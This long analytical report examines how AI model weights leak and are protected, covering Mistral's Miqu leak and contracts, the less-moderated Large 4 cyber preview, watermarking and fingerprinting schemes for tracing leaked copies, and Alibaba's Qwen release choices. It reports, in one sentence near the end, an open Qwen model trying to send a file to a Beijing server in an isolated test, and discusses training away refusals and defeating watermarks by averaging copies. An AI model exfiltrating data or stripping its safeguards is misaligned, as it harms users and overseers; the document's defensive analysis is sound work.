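The clauses about blame may still deter some leaks. Unlimited liability gives an employer a good reason to restrict access, and a watermark might discourage an employee who knows about it. But the enthusiast who leaked Miqu may never have seen the employer's contract. Mistral's contract is also with the employer, so any claim under it would be against the employer, who would decide whether to discipline the employee.

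An audit would have been too slow to contain the leak. The Miqu files appeared on Sunday 28 January 2024, and by 30 January volunteers had produced a copy suitable for further training. If Mistral had asked for an audit on 29 January, its staff could have arrived on 12 February under the direct contract, or an outside auditor on 11 March under the partner contract. Mistral would still have learned something about how the customer stored its files, which might have been useful in a lawsuit or before renewing the contract.

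A leak at one customer could also weaken Mistral's position with the others. Under the partner contract, information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the company that received it. A second customer holding the same model could argue that it no longer had to keep the weights secret. Mistral would probably answer that the weights are "highly confidential" under the Specific Access section, with no such exception, but it isn't clear who would win.

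Neither document requires a customer to encrypt the stored weights, log each time someone opens them, block copying to portable drives or give Mistral a list of people with access. Any of these would have made the Miqu leak harder or the leaker easier to find. Mistral may require them in individual deals, especially for its more valuable models. It may also have decided that such requirements would put off customers, since a company that hosts a model itself to be independent of its supplier is unlikely to welcome the supplier's rules about its network.

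### The three-week preview of Large 4

Mistral could avoid most of these problems with Large 4 because it was going to publish the weights anyway. From 6 October 2026, it ran a public preview in its own European data centres, open to anyone through the API. Nolan describes the preview as limited to select partners, which doesn't match Mistral's invitation to the public, but she may have meant a second, more privileged level of access.

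Mistral described that second level in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Until the release, it wrote, "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" would test the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, looking for ways to misuse it in realistic conditions.

The purpose was to let defenders do work that the public version might refuse. Engineers often have to prove that an attacker could exploit a security flaw before they can fix it, and a model trained not to help attackers may refuse to assist. Mistral says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading closed models, scored near zero on a test of reproducing and patching real flaws because they refused the task. Its own preview scored 82%.

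How Mistral lowered the moderation affects what a leak would have exposed. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or use filters on the server to block certain requests and answers. The developer can switch off a server filter for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. The effects of training are stored in the weights, so they remain in any copy. Mistral's phrase "the same model" suggests that it mostly loosened filters. Mistral hasn't explained the expanded capabilities, which could mean extra tools, different instructions or a separately tuned version.

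### Whether partners held the weights

Mistral hasn't said whether the vetted partners had copies. If they did, Mistral was repeating the Miqu arrangement with a much larger model. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises.

Partners more likely had hosted access than their own copies of the model. Mistral wrote that partners would "access" the model, and in the same announcement described self-hosting as a future option, saying that Large 4 "will be able to run on private cloud or on-premise". Three days later, its documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon", according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The model was also still in training, so a partner with its own copy would have had to install new files every few days or test a version that Mistral was already replacing.

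The hardware requirements also suggest that trials run on Mistral's machines. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, citing the documentation for SGLang, a program for running large models. Few organisations would set aside a machine like that for a three-week trial when they could use Mistral's.

The best reason for doubt is that the partners included state cyber-defence authorities, which may refuse to send details of unpatched flaws to any outside company. Mistral itself argues that defenders shouldn't depend on a provider who can cut them off. Mistral could have made an exception for one or two agencies without announcing it. Such an agency would probably guard files better than the average business, but foreign intelligence services would also target it, and they are a more serious threat than an over-enthusiastic employee.

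Hosted access closed the route by which Miqu leaked. At worst, a partner's employee could have passed on a password for the less moderated version, which would have been a real problem until Mistral noticed and cancelled it.

### What a leak in October would have cost

If the weights had leaked anyway in the first days of the preview, Mistral would have lost up to 23 days as the only company able to offer the model. Its prices give a rough idea of what that was worth. Cornelißen reports that Mistral charged $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens when the preview opened, and roughly half as much, $0.70 and $2.10, after the release. Some of the fall may reflect improvements that made the model cheaper to run, and some may reflect competition, since buyers could already get other open models that cost much less per task.

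A leaked copy of Large 4 would have been hard to use. Miqu spread quickly because the 4-bit file fitted on two gaming cards. Large 4 is about fourteen times as large, and even the compressed version that Mistral later published needs four data-centre GPUs. Most hobbyists would have had to wait for somebody to host it. Respectable companies would have held off because nobody outside Mistral had seen the licence and the official release was only weeks away. The most likely users were hosting firms that didn't mind the legal risk, well-funded criminals and foreign governments.

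The preview was much weaker than the published version at general coding, but not noticeably weaker at security work. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82% on reproducing and patching flaws, while the published model scored 79% on what appears to be the same test, CyberGym-E2E. The preview also solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. A thief would have had nearly all of this ability, and could have trained away the refusals that Mistral had put into the weights.

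However, attackers had other models to choose from. Mistral reports a score of 51% for its published model on a broader set of security tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Two Chinese open-weight models scored higher in the same comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). The DeepSeek version tested is labelled 1017, probably for 17 October, so it may not have been available on the first day of the preview. Even so, stolen Large 4 weights would have given a capable attacker little that wasn't already freely available or soon to be.

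The vetted partners would have lost some of their head start. In those three weeks they could look for flaws in their own systems with a version that refused fewer requests, while most other people had the moderated one. That is useful, but three weeks isn't long for a large organisation to find and repair flaws, and many of the partners were mainly evaluating the model. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ran it on an internal benchmark for analysing source code. Others used it for automated penetration testing, in which AI agents try to break into the company's own applications and report what they find.

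A leak would also have taken away Mistral's chance to delay the release or publish a weaker version if the testers had found something alarming. That chance is the best argument for a staged release in general, but it carries less weight here because Mistral had announced the month of publication before testing was complete. Cornelißen reports that during the preview Mistral did see that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. It released the weights two days after the planned date and promised stronger protections over the following months.

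People who run the weights themselves get those protections only if they download a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. The restrictions on cyber use were therefore effective for at most 23 days. A leak would have shortened that period, but most of the loss of security that people might blame on a leak came with the planned release on 29 October.

### After the release

Unlike Devstral 2's licence, Mistral's licence for Large 4 doesn't restrict companies by revenue. Any company may run the model internally, change it and build it into products, but a business that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Cornelißen points out that the boundary is unclear, because a company counts as a host if its customers have "meaningful control over the inputs" and the licence doesn't define how much control that is. A company offering an ordinary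 chatbot with a free text box might count as a host. Compared with a revenue limit, these terms help large banks and hurt small hosting companies.

Mistral continued to offer early access after Large 4's release. The next day, French trade papers reported that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the telecoms company Orange, would get early access to a specialised version of the model. This version is designed for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). Orange Cyberdefense also plans to test Large 4 in depth, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral had already said that Large 4 would be the basis for a new generation of specialised models.

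It is unclear from the reports whether Orange will hold the weights or use Mistral's servers. If it holds them, staff at an early-access customer could again copy an unpublished Mistral model, as with Miqu. The parallel is limited, because anyone can download the base model and a competent team could train it for similar work. A leak would reveal the specialised training, and comparing the stolen files with the public ones would show exactly which weights Mistral had changed. But the specialised version is presumably built to refuse less and attack more skilfully, so it would be more convenient than the public model for someone who wanted to break into computers.

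## Watermarks that trace a leaked copy

Mistral's contract with partner customers gives it strong claims against a company that leaks weights, but it can use them only if it knows which company that was. Customers normally all receive the same weights, so a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. Watermarks in the weights can identify the source.

### Two jobs and two kinds of mark

The easier use of a watermark is to prove that a model of unknown origin is the developer's own or was derived from it. Putting the same mark in every copy is enough for this.

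A watermark that only proves ownership doesn't identify who leaked a model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the Mistral leak as an example and argues that proof of ownership alone "provides no legal accountability". To trace a leak, the developer has to put a different mark in each customer's copy and record who received which. This is technically harder than proving ownership, because the developer must tell apart copies that are almost identical, possibly after someone has altered them, and a mistake means accusing the wrong customer.

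Developers can mark the weights with a pattern that someone with the right key can find in the file. They can also train the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, which many researchers call a fingerprint. Checking for the pattern requires the files, but a secret prompt works on any service that answers questions. Either method would have worked for Miqu, whose files were public. If a hosting company were quietly selling access to a stolen model, the developer would have to start with secret prompts and might need a court order to see the weights.

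Some developers also watermark the text a model writes, but this does little to protect the weights. The software that runs the model often adds the watermark, so people who have the weights can often avoid it by using different software.

Watermarks in model weights are older than today's language models. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2017 method for smaller neural networks and cites a 2019 method that gave each user a separate code.

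### A mark in the numbers

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to store a 32-bit code (a string of 32 zeros and ones) in a model's weights. The method is meant for models that pass through several companies, each of which adds its own mark. A developer could use the same procedure with a different key and code for each customer.

The method stores each bit in the sum of many weights, so no single weight matters much. The developer first chooses which weights it may change. It prefers weights that influence the model's answers, because anyone could overwrite unimportant ones without harming the model. It also prefers weights in parts of the model that change little under simulated compression. A secret key then determines whether each weight takes part in the mark, which bit it helps store, and whether it is added or subtracted in that bit's sum.

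For each bit, the developer adds some of the assigned weights and subtracts the others, according to the key. A positive total stands for 1 and a negative total for 0. About half of the totals will have the wrong sign at first, so the developer adjusts the weights until each total is on the correct side of zero by a fixed margin (0.5 in the experiments).

Suppose a bit should be 1, its total is −0.1, and the developer may edit 600 of the weights assigned to it. The total has to rise by 0.6, to 0.5, so each of those weights moves by 0.001, up if the key adds it and down if the key subtracts it. This takes no retraining. The developer repeats the code across many of the model's tables of weights, so the code survives damage to a few of them.

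To read the mark, the developer uses the key to find the same weights in the suspect file and recalculates the totals. Each table's totals then count as votes on its bits, with larger totals counting for more. The developer doesn't need the original model for this. Zhang and colleagues accept a match if at least 24 of the 32 bits (75%) agree with the expected code.

Such a mark can survive quantisation because of this margin. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so the errors mostly cancel in a sum of hundreds of weights. A bit flips only if rounding pushes its total past zero in enough tables to change the vote.

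The experiments used OPT, an older family of small language models, in sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers put four marks into each model and fine-tuned it three times on medical, legal or mathematical data, changing all the weights each time. They could still read every bit of every mark, even after quantising the largest model to 8 bits. At 4 bits they could read more than 90% of each mark, with at most three wrong bits out of 32. The marks hardly affected quality. The smallest model averaged 47.5% on three general tests before the process and 47.3% at the end.

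### A secret reply to a secret prompt

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) teach a model thousands of secret prompts and replies. To make a prompt, they pick a common English word and have a language model write a sentence that starts with it. Random strings would be easier to teach, but a company hosting a stolen model could recognise them as unnatural.

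The reply has to be unusual enough to identify the model but close enough to normal that learning it doesn't damage the model. The researchers rank the possible next words by the probability the model assigns them, skip the most likely ones until they have covered 80% of the probability, and choose at random among the next three. One prompt is a sentence about proteins that stops after "they play a vital role". Most models would probably continue with "in", but the marked model learns to continue with "as".

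They then fine-tune the model on these pairs. To limit side effects, they mix in text that the original model wrote and keep pulling the weights back towards their original values.

To test a suspicious service, the developer sends it the secret prompts and counts the expected replies. An unrelated model may give some of them by chance. Nasery and colleagues argue that it does so at most one time in three, because they chose each reply at random from three candidates. If the developer sends M prompts and requires m matches, the probability of a false alarm is then at most

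exp(−2(m − M/3)² / M).

Under this formula, using more pairs lowers the limit on false alarms. Suppose later changes have erased some of the pairs, so the developer requires matches on only half of the prompts. The false alarm rate is then at most about 1 in 260 with 100 prompts, and practically zero with 1,000. The true rate should be lower still, because the researchers found that most of the other public models they checked gave a typical secret reply less than 10% of the time.

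In one study, researchers put 24,576 prompt-and-reply pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with little loss of quality. An earlier design with natural prompts and completely random replies did noticeable damage beyond 256 pairs. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, 77% of the pairs survived in the standard setup of 1,024, and more than 60% survived in a setup of 8,192. When the marked model was merged in equal parts with a related unmarked one, 61% of 1,024 pairs still worked. That matters for a leak like Miqu, which people merged many times.

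### A different mark for every customer

Fine-tuning a separate model for each customer is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues avoid it for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them.

In one watermarking scheme, each customer's code has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains one small set of weight changes for each symbol at each position, 64 sets in all. To mark a customer's copy, it adds the 16 sets that spell out that customer's code to the model's weights. Training the sets took one to two hours on a single data-centre GPU for the two models the researchers timed, and making each further copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop processor.

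Each position in the code has its own secret prompt, which makes the router pick one of four experts, and the developer can tell the symbol from which expert was picked. The developer can also search the weights for the added changes. If it can only send questions to a service, it can compare the replies with those it would expect from each code.

The researchers tested five models, including Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with between 100 and 10,000 simulated customers. When they had a copy's weights, they always traced it to the right customer. Using only a copy's text replies to 128 questions, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials. The marked models kept about 97% of the originals' accuracy on average across four kinds of task, but some losses were larger. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, which a customer paying for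 a strong model might notice.

A similar problem arises when organisations train a model together without sharing their data, because each participant receives a working copy during training and could leak it. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give each participant a copy with its own secret-prompt mark. They report identifying the source of a leak almost every time, with a 1 to 2% loss in performance.

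Customers could also pool their copies to defeat the individual marks. The copies differ only where the marks do, so comparing them gives hints about the marks, and averaging several copies blurs all the marks. The usual defence is to use codes that overlap randomly, so that a group of customers still shares parts of the code.

Liu and colleagues averaged copies in this way and tried to identify the customers involved. With 100 customers, they could always identify at least one participant in groups of up to 30. With 10,000 customers, this worked only for groups of up to five, because more combinations of customers fit the same evidence. They advise the developer to accuse nobody if the evidence is ambiguous. Guo and colleagues detected up to eight participants in their most favourable setup.

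Nasery and colleagues apply the same principle to secret prompts, giving each prompt-response pair to a random quarter or so of the copies. In their simulation, 2,048 customers received copies and three of them worked together. The developer almost always identified at least one of the three if it had more than about 2,000 pairs in total. Running several copies side by side also multiplies the amount of computing the group needs.

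Pooling is less of a concern for a developer like Mistral, whose customers include competing banks and hospitals with little reason to work together. As far as anyone knows, the Miqu leak involved one person and one copy.

### What a mark survives

A watermark in a leaked file has to survive any changes made to the file before the developer saw it. For Miqu, the main change was quantisation. Fine-tuning and merging matter more for proving ownership of later models built on the stolen one, but they can also affect tracing because some customers legitimately train their copies further.

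| Researchers | Largest model in these tests | After 4-bit quantisation | After fine-tuning | After merging or averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | Over 90% of bits | 100% of bits at normal settings | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 billion | 100% detection, except 84% for one small model | About 70–80% of marked positions readable | Up to 8 copies averaged |
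| Nasery and colleagues | 8 billion | Not reported | 77% of 1,024 pairs | 61% of pairs in an equal merge |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 billion | All symbols from the weights, at least 84% from replies | At least 98% of symbols | At least one of up to 30 customers, out of 100 |

Guo and colleagues calculate that 70–80% of positions is enough. With 100,000 users, they put the chance of reading the right user's mark at 98.8% to 99.96%, depending on the model, and the chance of a match with any wrong user at 0.2% or less. They calculated these figures by assuming that the marked positions are independent, not by counting real errors. The method in *EditMark* (2025) stores a longer, 128-bit mark. Its extraction rate stayed above 90% after three rounds of fine-tuning on all but one of the models tested.

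These marks generally survive changes that leave the model about as good as before, because each mark is spread over many weights or many prompts. Compressing models to 2 bits prevented some methods from reading the marks, but it also made the models nearly useless. Very aggressive fine-tuning weakened Zhang and colleagues' mark, but they could still read 78% of its bits after their harshest test.

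However, most of these figures come from the method's inventors, and rivals' tests have found weaker results. Zhang and colleagues tested EmMark, a 2024 method designed to be robust, and could read only about half of its bits correctly after one round of fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing. With another method, ELLMark, they got a match for 176 of 200 wrong keys, so a developer using it to trace a leak would have accused almost everyone who had a copy. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) presents its own marks as robust and hard to spot, unlike those of two earlier designs, one of them by Nasery and colleagues.

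The tested models are also much smaller than the ones developers most want to protect. The largest has 30 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Miqu and a trillion for Mistral Large 4. Size probably helps, since a larger model has more weights in which to hide a mark, but the researchers didn't test that. They could also only try the attacks they thought of, so their results don't show what a skilled attacker could do with plenty of time. Such an attacker would be much harder to trace than an enthusiast who posts files to a message board.

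### An example with thirty customers

Suppose a developer gives 30 customers copies of a closed model, each marked with a random 64-bit code. Somebody quantises one copy, which flips 10% of the code's bits, and that copy then leaks. This error rate is close to the worst that Zhang and colleagues found with 4-bit quantisation, three wrong bits out of 32.

The developer reads the damaged code and compares it with all 30 codes on record. It should differ from the code of the customer whose copy leaked in about 6 of the 64 bits, or 10%. Any other customer's code is unrelated, so each bit matches half the time and about 32 bits should differ.

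The developer must now decide how many differing bits still count as a match. If it accepts up to 16, an innocent customer's code matches by chance about 4 times in 100,000. With 29 innocent customers, at least one matches in about one leak in 900. The true customer's code fails to match in about one leak in 7,000, because more than 16 of its bits have flipped.

A developer that worries more about false accusations can set a stricter limit of 12 differences. An innocent customer then matches in about one leak in 150,000, but the developer misses the true customer in about one leak in 100. Missing the true customer is probably less harmful, since the developer can still investigate in other ways, while a false accusation could end a good business relationship.

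Shorter codes produce more false matches. With 32 bits and the same rule that three quarters must match, an innocent customer has a 0.35% chance of matching. This is consistent with the one false match in 200 attempts that Zhang and colleagues observed with wrong keys. With 29 innocent customers, at least one would match in about one leak in ten. The true customer would usually match more closely, but the false match could still weaken the developer's case in court. Longer codes have few drawbacks, and Zhang and colleagues read a 512-bit mark without errors, though in a model that nobody had attacked.

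### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that each bit flips independently with a probability of 10%. Real damage may be clustered, for instance if fine-tuning changes one part of the model much more than the rest. The flip rate also depends on what happened to the file. If 25% of the bits flipped, the true customer's code would differ from the recovered one in about 16 places, and the developer would fail to identify the customer more than 40% of the time.

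The developer must also have marked every copy, recorded the codes correctly and kept the keys secret. If the leaked copy came from the developer's own offices and carried no mark, some customer's code would still look like the best match. A fixed limit on the number of differences allowed in a match keeps false matches to about one in 860 such leaks.

An accused customer could also argue that one of the developer's own employees may have leaked the model, since the developer made the marked copy and may have kept a duplicate with the same mark. Developers could weaken this argument by deleting each marked copy after delivery and keeping only the code, which also makes an accidental leak on their side less likely.

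Even a perfect match identifies only a company. Everyone there who can open the files uses the same marked copy, so the mark can't show which employee leaked it, or whether the leaker was a contractor or someone who broke into the company's network. The customer has to find that person, using records of who opened or copied the files. A developer could in principle give each engineer a separately marked copy, since making one takes seconds with the method of Liu and colleagues. But customers usually keep the model on a shared server, and the server's administrators could still copy that file.

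### Whether a mark deters anyone

A watermark can prevent leaks only if people know about it and fear the consequences, because it doesn't stop anyone from copying a file. Mistral's partner contract mentions its watermarks, but the engineers who handle the files may never see the contract. A notice next to the weights could state that this copy is registered to the company and traceable. Adding one would take almost no effort and wouldn't weaken the watermark, as long as the key stays secret.

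To be deterred, people also have to believe that the developer will act. Mistral announced no penalty after the Miqu leak, and any private punishment would have deterred only those who heard about it. An employee of another customer could reasonably have concluded that leaking an old model would bring only a mild public rebuke.

Acting on a mark also has drawbacks for the developer. If it sues, it loses a customer and worries the others, and it may have to reveal in court how it identified the copy. Nasery and colleagues assume that a secret prompt could become useless after one use, because other companies hosting the model could learn to block it. That is another reason to put thousands of pairs in a model. A developer with only ten would have to think carefully before using them against a minor offender.

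Watermarks are most likely to deter someone like the person who leaked Miqu, an employee with something to lose and little profit to make. They would not deter a burglar, because the watermark traces the copy to the company that was robbed. An intelligence service that stole a model would probably not publish it.

Marks also help customers who have done nothing wrong. If a copy leaks, a reliable mark lets the developer clear 29 of the 30 companies on the first day. Without one, all 30 would be under suspicion, and each would have to persuade the developer that its own staff weren't responsible.

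## Alibaba's open and closed Qwen models

Alibaba appears to let customers use its best model, Qwen4-Max, only on servers that it controls, so a customer's employee can't copy the weights as the Miqu leaker did. The company still publishes many models. It counts more than 460 in the Qwen family, with over 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Alibaba has changed which models it keeps closed more than once, and some coverage of Qwen4-Max is misleading about which ones it kept closed before.

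### Release by release

Since 2024, Alibaba has usually published its small and medium-sized models and kept the largest, which it calls Max, for paying customers. That year, after publishing the Qwen1.5 series, with up to 110 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen team offered a larger model, Qwen-Max-0428, through an API and a demonstration page. The larger model scored only slightly higher on MT-Bench, with 8.96 against 8.88 for the largest open one.

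Qwen2.5-Max followed in January 2025. Alibaba called it proprietary and directed customers to Model Studio, its platform for building on AI models. In September, Qwen (2025) released the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max, again through an API. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two models that Alibaba published under Apache 2.0 at about the same time, one for images and video and one for speech. Qwen3-Max scored just behind a smaller Qwen3 model on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, though Alibaba had not yet released the version that reasons at length before answering.

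In 2026 Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists open Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, fewer than the 235 billion in Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba published in September 2025. In August 2026 Alibaba published a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

| Date | Kept closed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | Qwen1.5, up to 110 billion parameters |
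| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Smaller Qwen2.5 models |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B |
| 2026, before August | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| August 2026 | Some features of Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max (text only), Qwen3.8-27B |
| November and December 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Qwen4-35B-A3B |

Before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had published the weights of a Max model only once, with Qwen3.8. Qwen wrote at the time that a Max-class model was going to open release "for the first time". Alibaba returned to its usual practice three months later by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", which implies that Alibaba normally published its best model. The plural is defensible only if "flagship" includes large open models outside the Max line, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

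### The exception in August

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service at the start of August and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Competition probably influenced the decision to release the weights. Other Chinese developers had been taking turns leading the open-weight rankings while Alibaba kept its best models closed, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after its rival Moonshot AI made the very large Kimi K3 available.

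The published model is less capable than the hosted one. It handles only text and always reasons before answering, which is slow and wasteful for simple requests. The hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and has built-in tools. Alibaba published the weights but kept these advantages for its paid service.

It also used a custom licence, although the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0. The DeepLearning.AI article likens the custom licence to the permissive MIT licence with two added conditions. Anyone whose use exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell the model as a service, or sell certain assistants built on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million a year. eWeek describes the $50 million as aggregate revenue over any twelve consecutive months, a threshold every large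 cloud company would pass.

Mistral used the same $20 million threshold for Devstral 2, but a company above it loses the right to use the model at all. Alibaba lets a bank of any size run Qwen3.8-Max internally but restricts companies that might compete with Alibaba Cloud. The $50 million annual threshold for the separate licence is about $4.2 million a month, so a growing hosting company would need that licence long before it had to credit the model. Neither article gives the licence's price, which could be a flat fee, a share of revenue or negotiated case by case.

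Few organisations can use the weights, because at one byte per parameter they take up 2.4 terabytes, about fifty times as much as the largest Miqu file. The model's Hugging Face page has shown as few as 978 downloads in a month. Most people who benefit from the release will use the model through hosting companies, which can compete with Alibaba on price or promise not to keep customers' data.

### How customers reach Qwen4-Max

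Developers could join the five-day preview of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 through a subscription called Token Plan, and other users could join through Alibaba's own apps, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The preview doesn't seem to have been limited to selected partners, and TechNode doesn't mention a less restricted version for vetted testers like the one Mistral offered with Large 4.

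Since the launch, developers have also been able to pay by the token through QwenCloud, Alibaba's developer service. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) lists three apps that include the model: Qwen Studio, QwenWork, which runs AI agents, and the coding tool Qoder. All of these are hosted, so customers receive only the model's output.

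Alibaba said at launch that it would publish smaller Qwen4 models. The launch post gave no sizes or dates and didn't mention opening Max, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Qwen's Hugging Face page had no Qwen4 weights when Park checked on 17 November. The first weights, for Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December.

That model is good enough to make the split tolerable for many users. It scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind Mistral Large 4 and five ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. According to the headline, it runs on 18 GB of memory, which many desktop computers have. One index is only a rough guide, and a trillion-parameter model probably does better on tasks the index doesn't cover. Still, a customer who can't send data to Alibaba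 has a reasonable alternative to Qwen4-Max.

### Whether closed weights leave Alibaba's servers

Closed Qwen models would most likely leave Alibaba's own servers through Apsara Stack, a version of Alibaba's cloud that runs in a customer's own building. Alibaba Cloud's *Apsara Stack* page is aimed at governments and large companies, and lists China Southern Power Grid as a customer. It advertises clusters of up to 15,000 GPUs and "on-premises deployment with full asset ownership". It also mentions "dedicated models" that Alibaba has tuned to work with its own hardware and software.

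The page doesn't name any Qwen models, so Alibaba could be installing only open models, closed models in a sealed form, or closed models as readable files. Full ownership of the assets might mean only that the customer owns the machines. If Alibaba installs closed models as readable files, it has the same problem as Mistral.

Since August, Alibaba has had less need to take that risk. An on-premises customer with enough hardware can run the published Qwen3.8-Max, and one with less can run Qwen4-35B-A3B. Either gives the customer a strong model without Alibaba having to trust the customer's staff. Closed installations are now less likely but still possible, because a ministry might insist on the newest model and Alibaba might find it hard to refuse a large state client.

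It is also unclear whether Alibaba gives closed weights to phone makers or carmakers. Alibaba tends to publish the models small enough to run in a phone or car, and the Apache 2.0 license lets manufacturers modify and ship them without a special agreement. A manufacturer might still negotiate an exclusive version, but the terms would probably not become public.

### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba's most plausible reason for keeping some models closed is money. DeepLearning.AI's article on Qwen3.7-Max suggested that Alibaba wanted its best models to earn revenue rather than reach as many people as possible. It noted that Alibaba had begun charging for Qwen Code, a coding tool, and that the Qwen team's leadership had changed. The article predates the August release, so it can't explain why Alibaba opened one model and closed the next. But the incentive remains, because when only Alibaba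 can serve a model, every paid request goes to its own cloud business.

Qwen4-Max is also cheaper to run. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67, partly because of lower prices and partly because the model used fewer tokens. The new design also helps by using about 71 billion parameters per token, down from 95 billion. If Alibaba published the weights, rival hosts would get the same efficiency.

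Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang quotes, said that closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems, and that publishing a model attracts developers faster than selling API access to it. Alibaba seems to accept this for smaller models, which far more developers can run. Publishing a 2.4-trillion-parameter model mostly helps hosting companies, so Alibaba gains fewer new users for each sale it risks losing.

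Safety is a weaker explanation because Alibaba hasn't offered it as one, though it did stress safety work at the launch. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data for defensive cyber tasks, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and trained the model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Keeping the weights closed helps this work last, since outsiders can't train the refusals away. But Alibaba had published a model of the same size three months earlier, which attackers can still use.

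Alibaba may also lose some customers abroad by closing the model. In October, Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes for business customers, said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A company worried by that could run an open model on a machine with no outside connection, but to use Qwen4-Max it would have to send its data to Alibaba.

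### China's draft export list

Chinese rules may soon affect this choice too. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft treats some ways of supplying a model differently from others.

The controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Alibaba would presumably need a licence to install such a model in a foreign customer's building. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, which should cover the Qwen3.8-Max weights. New open-source exports would get a simplified licensing procedure, so publishing a restricted model could still require approval.

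The draft therefore favours the way Alibaba already sells Qwen4-Max. A restricted model would be easiest to offer abroad through hosted access and hardest to offer if customers held the weights. It's less clear how the draft would treat a model that a Chinese company hosts on its own servers in another country. In 2025 Alibaba Cloud sold Qwen3-Max from both Singapore and Beijing, at different prices, which suggests that it kept a copy of the weights in Singapore. A regulator could treat that as permitted API access or as deployment overseas.

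The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it expects any Qwen model to be restricted. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max a month after the draft appeared, but Park's summary of the launch post doesn't connect the two, and Alibaba's earlier Max models were closed long before the draft.

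### What hosting leaves exposed

Because Alibaba hosts its closed Qwen models itself, someone trying to steal the weights would mainly have to go through its staff or systems. It isn't public how many employees can open the weight files or whether Alibaba encrypts them.

The size of Qwen4-Max gives some protection against theft. It has 2.4 trillion main parameters and 328 billion more in a separate table of word patterns, so at one byte each the weights take up about 2.7 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours, compared with six and a half minutes for the largest Miqu file. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a six-hour transfer if it looks unusual.

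Blocking every large upload of model weights might not work at Alibaba, because the company deliberately sent a similarly large set of files to Hugging Face in August. It could instead use separate accounts and storage for open models and require a second person to approve each publication. The approval would also catch mistakes such as choosing the wrong folder.

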